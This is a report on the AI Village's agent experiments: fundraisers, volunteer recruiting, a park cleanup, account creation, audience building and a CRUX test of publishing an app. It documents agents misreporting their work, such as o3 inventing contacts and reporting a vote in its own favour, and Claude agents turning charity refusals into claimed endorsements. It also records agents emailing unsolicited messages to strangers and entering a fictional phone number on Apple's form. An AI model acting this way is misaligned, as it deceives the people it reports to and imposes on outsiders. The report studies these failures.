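Even if the Village's agents had kept every dollar they raised in 2025, they could not have supported themselves, because the donations would not have paid for their computing. The gap was probably wider in 2026. AI Digest did not need to break even, since it was trying to find out what agents could do.

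### Why the second campaign raised less

Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were excited about watching the agents in 2026. Viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. They may have lost interest because they could no longer join in the chat, and because an AI fundraiser was less novel now that many people used agents at work. Tekofsky adds that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.

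Some evidence suggests that viewers mattered to the 2025 campaign. On its last day, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was emailing Number72, who had offered one SOL, a cryptocurrency coin, for the Malaria Consortium. The chat was open that year, so a viewer could watch an agent struggle, talk to it and decide to give within a few minutes. In 2026, viewers had to find the donation page without that conversation. But the donation totals don't include how donors found the campaign, so they don't show how much of the money came from viewers in either year.

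The effect of closing the chat also can't be separated from the loss of novelty, because both changes came between the two campaigns and both would be expected to reduce the number of people who felt involved. Separating them would take another campaign with the chat open. If donations recovered, the closed chat would look like the more important cause, and otherwise the loss of novelty would be more plausible.

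The rules on contacting people also differed between the two years, which Tekofsky's article doesn't discuss. In 2025 the agents could write to strangers without permission. In 2026 they could post freely only until Binksmith's ban, and later had to wait for approval. The restrictions may have reduced donations, but the agents' messages to strangers had not obviously worked in 2025 either, and their early posts in 2026 annoyed some forum readers.

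The restrictions also help explain why the agents spent so much time addressing other AIs. In *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, gemini-3-1-pro gave Binksmith's ban as the reason for moving to sites that welcome agents. Tekofsky instead says the agents had just spent a week talking to AIs outside the Village and continued in the same way. Both may be right, in which case the rule partly caused the choice of audience, and the rule and the audience are not independent causes.

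The dates of the 2026 donations offer a weak test of whether better materials helped. Six people gave $235 in roughly the first nine days. The agents then corrected their target, made the videos and games, and wrote more for human readers, and another 11 people gave $275 over about two weeks. The number of donors per day rose slightly, while the amount per day fell. The materials may still have helped, since the people most interested in the Village had probably given already and donations might otherwise have stopped.

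In 2026, the agents also chose a different charity and donation site, and a new agent had to rebuild the Twitter audience. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hundreds of followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 had barely ten. For the first part of the campaign, the agents aimed for about a ninth of the money they needed to set a record, which may have made them less ambitious.

The totals can't show how much each change contributed, because there was only one campaign each year and the two differed in many ways. But more capable models were not enough to raise more money. The 2026 agents could produce a large website and a promotional video, both beyond anything the 2025 agents had made, but they still had trouble reaching potential donors. Tekofsky likewise rejects the idea that the older models were better fundraisers, and describes the Village as a field experiment that can't isolate causes.

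Researchers could use the Village's published transcripts to answer some of the remaining questions. For example, they could count the requests that staff refused or left waiting, and see which sites the agents would have used. They could also check how often donors mention the chat, a video or a particular post. This would narrow down how donors found the campaign, though not what they would have done under other conditions.

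The agents do not seem to have run a third fundraiser. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page lists the organisation's posts up to at least July 2026, and none announces one, although AI Digest might not have posted about a small appeal. From July, staff gave the agents individual goals to maximise. By October, Gemini 3.1 Pro's goal was to gain followers on the site delve.town, according to its notes on AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) profile page. In early November, Tekofsky noticed that it was also posting repetitive messages on Twitter and told it to stop.

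## Recruiting unpaid human helpers for events, studies and a park cleanup

The AI Village's agents have also asked people for their time. Four of their goals depended on it: a story reading in June 2025, an experiment on human subjects that September, a park cleanup in February 2026 and a showcase in June 2026. Each attracted between 13 and 39 people, counting sign-ups for the cleanup. Staff, viewers and volunteers did much of the work, though their share varied by goal.

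### A story reading in Dolores Park

After the first fundraiser, staff let the agents choose their next goal, and they decided to write an interactive story. Staff hinted that this was unambitious for a team of leading models. The agents then added an idea from Twitter and set out to celebrate the story with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people attended.

OpenAI's o3 led the agents' search for a venue, working from a budget it had made up. Over 26 days it sent one email to a venue, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three and Claude Opus 4, which joined partway through, sent four. One venue would have cost at least $7,500. Oakland's public library had a free room, but it closed at 5:30pm and the agents had planned to start at 7pm. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a model-written summary, staff ended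 the search eight days before the event by telling the agents to pick a public park. o3 picked Dolores Park in San Francisco.

The agents also spent more than eight of the goal's 48 running hours looking for a mailing list that didn't exist. o3 announced that it had 93 contacts and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, while viewers repeatedly told them that there had never been any. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. o3 also promised three more lists, including one from its "personal alumni Slack". Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* points out that o3 had no such Slack.

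Viewers, who could still post in the chat, urged the agents to vote on whether o3 should stay in charge. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts that o3 reported a result in its own favour without checking the votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked them and found that nine of the 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position.

The agents made several sign-up forms with links that didn't work, partly because they typed the addresses from memory, until viewers taught them to copy and paste. Two days before the event, when the agents thought nobody was coming, Claude Opus 4 opened the form and found eight real replies.

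Staff provided someone to stream the event but told the agents to find their own host. Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also asked for a host on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo got the job by answering that post. Schiavo says in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she was only vaguely aware of AI Digest's experiments at the time and volunteered mostly out of curiosity. She also thought that early examples of people responding kindly to a small, harmless request from an AI system might help future cooperation with such systems.

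The agents gave Schiavo little support beforehand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered her first message within 15 minutes and promised a step-by-step guide, which never arrived. She wrote three more times, not realising that the agents had gone offline until the following evening. The slides reached her 22 minutes before she was due at the park. During the reading, one of the audience's choices led to a part of the story that made no sense, and she had to ask the agents through the chat to fix it.

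The agents wrote the story, made the slides and the form, publicised the event and found the host. Staff solved the venue problem, and Schiavo ran the reading in the park. She may also have attracted much of the audience, which she remembers as mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, along with others interested in AI safety. One person told her they had flown in from Texas.

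That evening, the agents were trying to order Schiavo a cheese pizza without a credit card when a man from a nearby running group offered three pizzas his group couldn't finish. Anyone who saw only the request and the pizzas would have wrongly credited the agents with getting them.

### An experiment with 39 participants

In September 2025, staff gave six agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents chose to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in its recommendations. Their design had 18 conditions (3 × 3 × 2), each a different version of what a participant might see. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, Claude Opus 4.1 calculated that they needed 126 people (seven per condition), but they got 39.

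The early plans relied on things the agents didn't have, such as rooms, staff and money for participants. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* says AI Digest stepped in with three messages because it worried that the agents would mislead people about payment, confidentiality and ethics approval. Staff also suggested recruiting through Twitter, email and human helpers, and paid for an upgrade when the free version of the survey software stopped at ten responses.

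Two Claude agents did almost all the work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a large email campaign, mostly to addresses it had invented, and then posted on Twitter. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote individually to more than 25 professors at universities such as MIT and Stanford and got essentially no response. Reddit, LinkedIn and Discord blocked the agents in various ways. Several requests for human helpers got no answer in time, and one helper posted the survey on only one Discord server, though the agents had hoped for eight.

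Tekofsky thinks the methods suggested by staff were the most effective, but doesn't break down the 39 responses by method. Twitter probably brought in most of them, given how the emails and helper requests went. The participants were mainly men aged 25 to 34 with college degrees.

Recruiting went relatively well, but the 39 participants' answers were useless for the study. The survey asked for the last digit of each person's birth year, which the agents had meant to use to sort people into the 18 conditions. They never built the sorting, so there were no groups to compare, and they discovered this only when Claude Opus 4.1 exported the data at the end. Even if the sorting had worked, each condition would have had only about two people.

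### The park cleanup

In the second week of February 2026, staff told a newer group of agents to adopt a park and get it cleaned. The agents looked through records of complaints to city authorities and chose two parks, Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* describes the week, again in a summary written by a model.

Several agents formally requested human helpers at both parks, but nobody replied. They also built systems for registering volunteers and collecting evidence, and struggled for hours with a Google Form whose owner none of them could identify. Some had counted on publicising the cleanup through Twitter accounts that turned out to be nonexistent or not publicly visible.

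The most useful help came from someone the agents hadn't approached. A person using the name bearsharktopus-dev offered to spread the word on Tumblr and later organised a group of volunteers. In tags on a Tumblr post, they described the project as "what I've always wanted AI to be". Before the planned cleanup, they also cleaned a park in Philadelphia and sent the agents a report with photographs.

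The agents had published articles on why parks get dirty, and at least one other volunteer, for Mission Dolores, said that one of these had caught their attention. The agents also had trouble with logistics. On the fourth day, Gemini 3 Pro noticed that their documents gave the wrong address for Devoe Park, which would have sent people to another park three miles away. San Francisco's parks department said it needed three to four weeks' notice, so the agents postponed the cleanup there.

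By Friday the agents had 13 sign-ups, ten for Devoe Park and three for the postponed event. The volunteers were arranging the details among themselves in a GitHub discussion, where bearsharktopus-dev joked that the robots still had to work out that everybody was coming on Saturday at noon. Many of the agents' confirmation emails had gone to spam quarantine, and their calendar file had the wrong date.

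No turnout figure has been published for the Saturday. AI Digest's summary credits the agents with "successfully recruiting real humans to clean a park", but its account ends the day before the cleanup. Binksmith mentions the cleanup among the Village's projects without giving a turnout. The Philadelphia cleanup is therefore the only one recorded as having happened.

Sign-ups predicted attendance poorly. In 2025 the agents knew of eight sign-ups two days before the reading, and 23 people came. At the June 2026 showcase, fewer people came than had signed up.

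### The 2026 showcase

For the showcase, staff asked four of the newest agents to organise a public event in San Francisco, and assigned Schiavo to help them from the start. She offered two venues, and the agents chose one called The Fold within hours. AI Digest reports that more than 70 people said on the invitation site Partiful that they would come. Fifteen came, about one in five, and the venue had room for roughly 150.

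| | Story reading, June 2025 | Showcase, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from goal to event | About a month | Five days |
| Target | 100 people | No number given |
| Venue | Public park, after staff ended the search | Hired venue that Schiavo suggested |
| How Schiavo joined | Answered an agent's tweet | Assigned by AI Digest |
| Sign-ups | 8, two days before | More than 70 |
| Attendance | 23 | 15 |

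The newer agents prepared far better. Claude Opus 4.8 caught a wrong street number before it went on the flyers. Claude Fable 5, which joined on the second day, reviewed the plans from the point of view of a shy guest who wouldn't ask for help, and found an activity where such a guest would have got stuck. The same day, the agents fixed the problems it reported. They also didn't rely on an imaginary mailing list, as the 2025 agents had until someone corrected them. Even so, they drew about a third fewer people than the 2025 agents, just as the second fundraiser raised less money than the first.

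Saying yes on Partiful takes one click and isn't a commitment, which may explain part of the gap between sign-ups and attendance. The fall from 23 to 15 is harder to explain. The 2025 event may have benefited from being what AI Digest believes was the first of its kind, and from an open chat where viewers had followed the preparations for a month. The showcase also had less than a week of publicity. One event in each year isn't enough to separate these causes.

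On the night of the event, the agents depended on Schiavo as much as they had in the park. Claude Opus 4.8 was condensing its notes when she gave the first cue, and took 69 seconds to respond. Kimi K2.6 missed its turn twice, and Schiavo eventually told the others to improvise. When an attendee held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent identified it as a utility knife, another as a strap or piece of cloth, and a third as a blank white rectangle. Two of Schiavo's friends helped with the demonstrations and games.

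### Emails to charities and journalists

In October and November 2025, between the experiment and the cleanup, the agents wrote to people who had shown no interest in them. Their goal was first to reduce global poverty and then to create a popular daily puzzle game. For the first goal, they built an online tool that checks which benefits a person may qualify for, and the Claude agents tried to persuade charities to use it. For the second, they copied the New York Times game Connections and promoted their version to games journalists and podcast hosts.

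Most of the roughly 300 emails the agents tried to send over the two projects went to invented addresses. Heifer International, which works on poverty, was the only charity to reply. One of its representatives wrote back to Claude Opus 4.1 and another to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the tool down.

Tekofsky traced how the agents came to report these refusals as endorsements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". It then wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted it and that one or two more charities were about to follow. Claude Opus 4.1 later claimed in emails that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. Opus had correctly understood the rejection it received, and its notes still contained that rejection alongside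 Sonnet's claim.

The emails about the puzzle game were mostly accurate at first, but false claims appeared after the first five or ten. Claude Haiku 4.5 said that major healthcare organisations were using the game, Claude Opus 4.1 said that teachers were, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied testimonials and user numbers. No misleading message had circulated among the agents, so a misunderstanding between them can't explain these claims. The problem wasn't confined to Anthropic's models, because some of GPT-5's seven emails contained false endorsements. All seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were truthful.

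Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the Claude agents' reasoning about these emails. However, Tekofsky later reported that a wider review of 109,000 summaries of the Village agents' reasoning found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did so. Whatever the agent intended, a charity that adopted the tool because it believed Heifer had adopted it would have given its help because of a false belief.

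There is no sign that this happened. AI Digest says the poverty project had no real-world impact, and its summary says no charity replied, although Heifer refused twice. The invented addresses probably also limited the damage. A more capable agent that found the right addresses but still exaggerated would mislead more people.

In March 2026, agents trying to reach AI systems outside the Village were still reporting contacts that hadn't taken place. AI Digest says they repeatedly announced that they had opened GitHub discussions that didn't exist. The agents had to go back and check which of more than 30 attempts were real.

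### Thank-you messages and the approval rule

The complaints came at Christmas, after staff asked the agents on 22 December 2025 to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. Each act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Most of the agents decided to send thank-you emails. This time they found real addresses, in some cases through a GitHub feature that reveals a programmer's email address even if their profile hides it.

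AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) says the agents carefully checked for Gmail's confirmation message and looked in the Sent folder to verify that each email had gone out. This confirmed delivery, but staff had asked for evidence of appreciation. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness. The summary records one clearly warm reply to the thank-you messages, from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, who restores chairs.

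Others were angry. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied only "Stop." Software developer Dan Abramov told Claude Opus 4.5 that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked it to confirm that it had raised the matter with the other agents. Rob Pike, who co-designed the Go programming language, posted his email publicly and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

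In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) used the Village's public records to reconstruct how Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's address and written to him. Willison mainly objected that nobody had reviewed the messages before they reached strangers, since he thought only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also criticised AI Digest's earlier article on the charity emails for focusing on the agents' mistakes, which he thought were predictable.

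Binksmith replied that staff should probably have acted during the poverty project, when the agents began writing to organisations. He thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but admitted that people had reacted more negatively than AI Digest had predicted. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* quotes Binksmith's defence that it is valuable to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. Hawking was unconvinced, and compared the $1,984 raised for charity with the cost of training and running the models.

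On 26 December, staff added an instruction to the agents' prompts not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. Later that day, staff extended the ban to comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, because some agents had already begun preparing contributions to other people's software instead. Willison at first thought removing the agents' email accounts would be better. He then realised that the agents could use their computers to sign up for free email elsewhere, so they would need an instruction anyway.

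The agents complied quickly. They wrote a guide to kindness based on consent and, at the suggestion of a member of the public, built a web form where people could ask them for help. They asked Binksmith to approve it but had received no answer by the end of the day.

This ban led to the approval rule, which replaced it during the April 2026 fundraiser. The rule was meant to prevent a misjudgement the agents had already made with the Christmas emails, when they counted a message as a kindness as soon as they had sent it.

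### Volunteers and people the agents asked

People who chose to join gave these projects far more than people the agents approached. Schiavo answered a public post and then ran an event, and bearsharktopus-dev joined uninvited and organised a group. The more than 25 professors the agents approached gave the experiment almost nothing, the formal requests for cleanup helpers went unanswered, and some of the programmers who received thank-you emails demanded that the emails stop. The summary of the cleanup also suggests that people engage more readily when they choose to take part than when an agent formally asks them.

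However, when Claude Opus 4 needed a host for the reading, it emailed two people directly and both said yes. They had already signed up for the event, so direct requests may work well enough once someone has shown an interest. The approval rule allows for this by letting agents reply freely to people who wrote to them first.

The numbers also don't show that an email is less likely to succeed than a public post. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than 400 Twitter followers by the end of the story project, and AI Digest mentions only one offer to host in response to the model's post, from Schiavo. That is roughly one offer per 400 followers. If personal emails worked equally well, 25 of them would produce 25/400 ≈ 0.06 offers on average, so an agent would usually get none. Filling in a survey is easier than hosting an event, so the professors' silence is slightly stronger evidence that emails work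 less well, but 25 people is still a small sample.

A public post does bother people less than an unwanted email. Followers who aren't interested can scroll past a post, whereas an email interrupts its recipient and may mislead them if it is false. An agent that needs one helper can therefore ask hundreds of people on Twitter without annoying many of them, while emailing that many would bring complaints.

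### How much help came from the Village's followers

Another explanation for much of this help is that it came from people who already followed the Village or belonged to the same social circles. Schiavo's description of the audience in Dolores Park supports this, as does the jump in showcase sign-ups after AI Digest's newsletter went out. Tekofsky acknowledges that viewers often served as the agents' audience in 2025 and names them as the main source of that year's donations. The young, educated, mostly male participants in the experiment could also have been Village followers, though a survey that an AI posted on Twitter might attract similar people anyway.

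The cleanup is the best counterevidence. According to AI Digest's summary, its volunteers found the project through social media, and one mentioned an article rather than the Village. The summary doesn't include whether they had heard of the Village before.

Both explanations could be partly right, because following the Village is one way of choosing to take part. If people volunteer because a public invitation interests them, an unknown agent with an appealing project could also find helpers. But if they volunteer because they enjoy following this particular experiment, an unknown agent would find far fewer, and the Village's results would overstate what agents can generally get.

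Asking each participant how they heard about the project would help settle this. The agents could have added that one question to their event sign-up forms or to the feedback survey they sent after the reading. A stronger test would be for an agent to recruit twice for the same kind of event, saying both times that it is an AI but mentioning the Village in only one of the two attempts.

The approval rule now makes ordinary Village projects less informative on this point, because most people the agents can still write to freely presumably already know about the Village. Unless staff approve more messages to outsiders, future helpers are likely to be followers, even if the agents could have recruited outsiders.

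## Opening accounts and building an audience

Most websites let only registered users post, so agents need accounts to reach people who don't already follow the Village. Agents have found it easier to get accounts than to get people to read their posts. In one week of March 2026, the Village's agents joined at least eight new platforms. The next month, GPT-5.4 struggled to gain even ten followers on Twitter.

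### Accounts that staff supply

Staff give each agent Google and GitHub accounts, which make other sign-ups unnecessary. The agents store their projects in a shared GitHub organisation. Binksmith mentions that the organisation holds an access token, a kind of password for programs, for the web company Cloudflare. The token lets agents put websites online without opening a hosting account, a step that one of METR's agents had failed to complete with two companies in 2023.

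The Google account helps most, because many sites have a "Sign in with Google" button. When an agent presses it on Substack, for example, Google checks that the agent is logged in and sends Substack a signed confirmation of the agent's name and email address. Substack then opens an account under that address, so the agent doesn't need to choose a password or wait for a confirmation email.

Accounts opened this way depend on the agent's Google account. An agent that uses the button on ten sites has eleven accounts, including the Google account that people registered for it. If Google or AI Digest closes that account, the agent may lose access to the other ten. A count of eleven would overstate both what the agent did by itself and how secure its access is.

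Sites can also add their own checks. In November 2025, staff asked each agent to start a Substack blog and find it an audience. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), a model-written summary, reports that most of them immediately met CAPTCHAs, missing sign-in buttons or verification steps that kept repeating. Seven still published a first post by that evening.

Some agents got an account but then couldn't use the site. Tekofsky reports that during the merchandise contest of summer 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks trying to list a product and clicking in the wrong places. The other agents opened shops, but after the contest they found that their T-shirts came in only one size because they had misunderstood Printful's interface. Agents also had trouble with accounts that were supplied to them. On the last day of the poverty project that October, they needed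 to correct the indentation of one file by two spaces but couldn't, partly because of login failures on GitHub.

### Accounts that sites closed and agents lost

Tekofsky recounts that Reddit suspended o1 during the first fundraiser for being a bot. The agent had been collecting "karma", the approval that many Reddit forums require before a user may post. Reddit also blocked the agents' attempt to promote their benefits tool in October 2025, and they emailed charities instead.

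In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro accidentally tweeted its own password while publicly asking for technical support, and Twitter then suspended its account. AI Digest's timeline reports the suspension but doesn't give the reason. Twitter may have reacted to the leaked password or to signs that a bot was posting. Anyone who saw the tweet in time could have taken over the account.

In other cases the agents held back. The Claude models in the first fundraiser refused to tick a box labelled "I am not a robot", presumably because the statement would have been false. GPT-4.1 took on the task of opening a Twitter account, then abandoned the task. Kozobarich noticed that agents were still hesitant to create social media accounts during the 2026 fundraiser. A count of sign-ups doesn't distinguish these cases from failures. METR's overseers had overridden refusals to find out what their agents could do.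 The Village's staff generally let agents act as they are inclined to, so the Village's record probably understates how many accounts the same models could open.

An agent also has to keep track of its login details. One Village agent stopped recording that it had a Twitter account. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost its API key for The Colony, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, and spent a lot of time trying to recover it. An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request. DeepSeek-V3.2 relies on such keys more than the other agents do because it can't process images and works by typing commands.

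Even on sites for agents, a person sometimes helps with registration, as a future donor did with Gemini 3.1 Pro's Moltbook account.

Agents were identified more openly on the Effective Altruism Forum than they had been on Reddit. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 posted there from accounts with "bot" in their names, so the readers who downvoted their fundraising updates knew that bots had written them.

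### Publishing an app through Apple

The App Store test from early 2026 has the most detailed record of an agent using supplied accounts. It was the first experiment from CRUX, a research group that runs open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, messy task in a real setting and researchers judge it by reading its logs closely. Tekofsky belongs to the group, so CRUX and the Village are not entirely independent sources of evidence.

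CRUX tested whether an AI agent could publish an app in Apple's App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a popular scaffold, and had almost complete control of a virtual Mac. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* explains that the researchers kept the app simple because they were interested in the paperwork. Apple requires certificates, screenshots, a public privacy policy and several questionnaires, and its reviewers can reject an app for technical or policy reasons. The agent would succeed if the app appeared in the store. The researchers also counted how often they had to step in, and how many of those times were the agent's fault.

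They supplied a Gmail account, a GitHub account and an Apple developer account. Apple's rules require a person to set up the developer account, so someone had done this before the test began.

The researchers told the agent that they were testing it. They thought that hiding this from a capable model was becoming impractical, and that an agent that gets an app published has shown it can, even if it knows about the test. They also told it that they would count unnecessary requests for help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, so the result isn't evidence that it could have passed one. Before the real attempt, they held two rehearsals that stopped before contacting Apple.

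Only one intervention was avoidable. The agent had lost track of its login details, and a team member suggested reusing the ones it already had. The agent searched its notes, found an API key stored on the computer and used that instead of logging in. The researchers regard the episode as a failure of memory.

The researchers noticed a second mistake only when they read the logs. Apple asked for a phone number on its form, and the agent entered one from a range reserved for fiction. It could have asked for a real number, as it had asked about the login details. Apple approved the app anyway, though the false number might have been an obstacle with a company that called it.

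The agent spent most of the money waiting for Apple's decision:

| Stage | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the computer, logging and accounts | About $50 and eight hours of the researchers' time |
| Building and submitting the app | $25 |
| Checking for Apple's decision over ten days | About $975 |

The researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of every 30. Partway through the wait, the agent began, unprompted, to hand the checks to helper agents and keep shorter notes. This cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At 12 checks an hour, each check then cost about 25 cents, so checking once a day for ten days would have cost about $2.50. Someone trying to publish an app cheaply this way might pay little more than the $25.

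The result worried the researchers enough that they told Apple's security team about it four weeks before publishing. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* warns that spammers could soon submit thousands of apps, since they would need to prepare the computer only once. Eight hours of preparation spread over 1,000 apps comes to about half a minute each. But a person would still have to approve releases and handle some logins, and Apple could close a developer account that submitted many bad apps. Repeatedly replacing closed accounts might be harder for a spammer than producing the apps.

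The test was a single run in which Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so it doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its screenshots in the store had visible formatting errors. The researchers were testing publication, so they didn't ask the agent to find users.

### Followers and subscribers

The Village's agents have had mixed results building audiences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened its Twitter account at the start of the first fundraiser and had more than 400 followers about 11 weeks later, or roughly 36 new followers a week. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers in a three-week campaign, or about three a week. The older model gained followers about ten times as fast.

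Tekofsky sees a pattern across models, with Claude Sonnet models doing well on social media and OpenAI's doing badly. The models may explain the difference, but the closed chat, the loss of novelty and the rules on contacting strangers could have reduced GPT-5.4's followers, as well as the 2026 campaign's donors. A fairer comparison would give both models new accounts and the same goal in the same month.

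The best result on Substack came faster, when Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers in a week during the blogging project of November 2025. A report by Tekofsky, which the project's newsletter, AI Village (2026), dates to 2 February, gave the number as 106, so the blog had gained only eight more subscribers in about nine weeks.

The first 98 subscribers may have been mostly Village viewers, who could all subscribe in the first week, leaving few people to sign up later. Claude Opus 4.5 may also have put less work into the blog once staff had set a new goal, though the agents were still publishing predictions about AI to their followers in December. A blog that kept growing while its author posted regularly would be better evidence that the author could attract strangers.

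A few of the subscribers might have been other agents, since about 11 agents were working on the project and they promoted one another's blogs. If the other ten had all subscribed to Claude Opus 4.5's blog, it would have had 88 human subscribers.

Some agents looked for readers on other people's blogs. Claude Haiku 4.5 led a campaign to post comments on blogs about data analysis. The comments used a story about a dashboard that had shown one visitor when there had been 121. The agents reported 50 placements and a success rate of 100%, but they had also run into compulsory logins, paywalls and closed comment sections, so the rate must leave out the sites where they couldn't post. There is no record of whether the comments brought in any subscribers.

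Several agents then stopped blogging to help o3 repair an automated process on GitHub, which failed at least 17 times in a row. Claude Opus 4.5 and others later called this gullibility.

The blogs had some attentive human readers, several of whom argued with the agents about consciousness in the comments. When o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 were about to leave the Village, a reader named Ophira made them a memorial poem out of text characters.

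### Output, audience and influence

*Output* is the material an agent publishes, and the agent can increase it alone. It can't do the same with its *audience*, or with its *influence*, which is the difference the material makes to what people do or believe. Agents have produced enormous amounts of output without gaining much of the other two:

| Agent and place | Output | Audience | Known response |
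|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Twitter, 2025 | Regular posts | More than 400 followers | An offer to host an event, among others |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Substack, 2025 | A blog | 98 subscribers in a week | Not recorded separately |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ClawPrint, 2026 | 187,270 comments | At most 36 other writers | Hardly any replies |
| Claude Opus 4.5, YouTube, 2026 | At least ten videos | 76 views for one of them | Some appreciative viewers |
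| Gemini 2.5 Pro, poetry, 2026 | More than 4,400 poems | Unknown | Unknown |

The YouTube videos came from a week in May 2026 when staff asked every agent to run a channel for human viewers. Staff wanted one to ten videos from each agent and preferred quality to quantity. Several agents published ten on the first day. Tekofsky told them this was the opposite of the goal and limited them to one upload a day, according to AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026). The limit may not have held, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had published more than 40 videos by the end of the week, according to the same model-written summary. GPT-5.5 published nothing because it couldn't properly check the sound.

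The video with 76 views was Claude Opus 4.5's *The Art of Noticing*, which included a hidden red balloon and a 40-second exercise for the viewer. Staff had told the agents not to promote their videos, so the view count is weak evidence of how many viewers an agent could attract by trying. It does suggest that publishing a video is not enough to bring in a large audience.

In July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro's goal became writing a serial novel for the web, and by mid-October the novel had passed 3,000 chapters. According to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, it then turned to poetry and had written more than 4,400 poems by 6 November, on subjects including desserts, sauces and farm tools. Claude Opus 4.8 edited and published the work, and often caught duplicate titles. There is no figure for how many people read any of it.

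Kozobarich attributes this kind of overproduction to open-ended goals, which have no clear end, so agents make up their own signs of progress and often choose the wrong ones. Agents can easily count videos or comments, and the count rises whenever they work, but it is harder for them to find out how many people care about a video, and that number may not rise at all.

A small audience can help an agent more than a large volume of posts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Larissa Schiavo through a request on Twitter, and she then hosted the reading in Dolores Park. There is no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 got anything comparable from its 187,270 comments.

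Publishing a lot of content may sometimes help, though. Claude Opus 4 won the 2025 merchandise contest with a profit of $126, compared with about $40 for its competitors, after publishing many promotional articles on the site Telegraph. The customers were often Village viewers, who could follow the contest directly, so the articles may not have caused the sales.

An agent can also briefly get the attention of people who never chose to hear from it, but this does not give it an audience. At Christmas 2025, GPT-5.2 sent a thank-you note to the Carpentries, an educational non-profit. Willison describes this as spamming.

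### What an audience of agents is worth

Claude Opus 4.6 left an average of about 56 comments on each of ClawPrint's 3,366 posts, while the other 36 writers each left about five comments in total.

Claude Opus 4.6 almost certainly posted its 187,270 comments with a program. Gemini 2.5 Pro has averaged 176 computer actions an hour in the Village. At that rate, 187,270 actions would take more than 1,000 hours, or about a year at the 20 hours a week the Village was then running. But Claude Opus 4.6 had been available for less than four months when Tekofsky published the figure. When an agent posts with a program, the number of comments is almost useless as a measure of its effort, and even less useful as a measure of how many people read them.

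The agents had come across many of these platforms in March 2026, when staff asked them to contact AI agents outside the Village. They held live conversations with more than 15 outside agents, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026). Some of these used A2A, a standard format for messages between agents.

The Village's agents could reach fewer agents than directories listed. They found at least 96 in online registries, but only about 30% (around 29) had a working address. The others returned errors or asked for payment. A site called Ridgeline was tracking more than 120,000 agents, but nobody knows how many would have answered a message.

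Those that did answer were sometimes useful. An agent on the network Mycelnet analysed the Village's records and reported that its agents sent about twice as many messages in the first half hour of a session as later on. CogniRelay, a project that helps agents carry information from one session to the next, let Claude Opus 4.5 try its system, and the agent's first productive action then came after 22 seconds instead of 68. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the result comes from a single agent and was reported in a model-written summary.

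The agents also tried to comment on a proposal about AI identity from NIST, the US standards agency, but their emails were quarantined and they ran into a website error. An outside Claude agent called Hermes and its human companion, Carla, helped them submit the comment. The summary doesn't separate Hermes's work from Carla's, and Carla may have been the one who could get past the obstacle.

These contacts were valuable because the other side had something to offer, such as a tool, analysis or a person with better access. A fundraiser needs money, which most agents don't have, so an appeal to agents works only if they pass it on to people who do. This can happen, since one donor to the 2026 campaign gave jointly with an agent. But the campaign had only 17 donors, so it probably didn't happen often.

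It is also hard to tell how many independent readers an account has on a site for agents, because one person could run many or all of its followers, and people can pose as agents. Fortune (2026) reports that the origin of posts on Moltbook is difficult to prove. It quotes Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the site contains a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing that people have steered.

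Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed a related problem during the 2026 fundraiser. The Village's agents were mostly talking among themselves on the agent platforms, so Gemini sensibly made a list of discussions to avoid. When it later shortened its notes, it turned the reason for the list into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky traced the warning back to the original entry. Gemini also tried to post on Hacker News and LessWrong, two forums for people, and found that its writing didn't look human.

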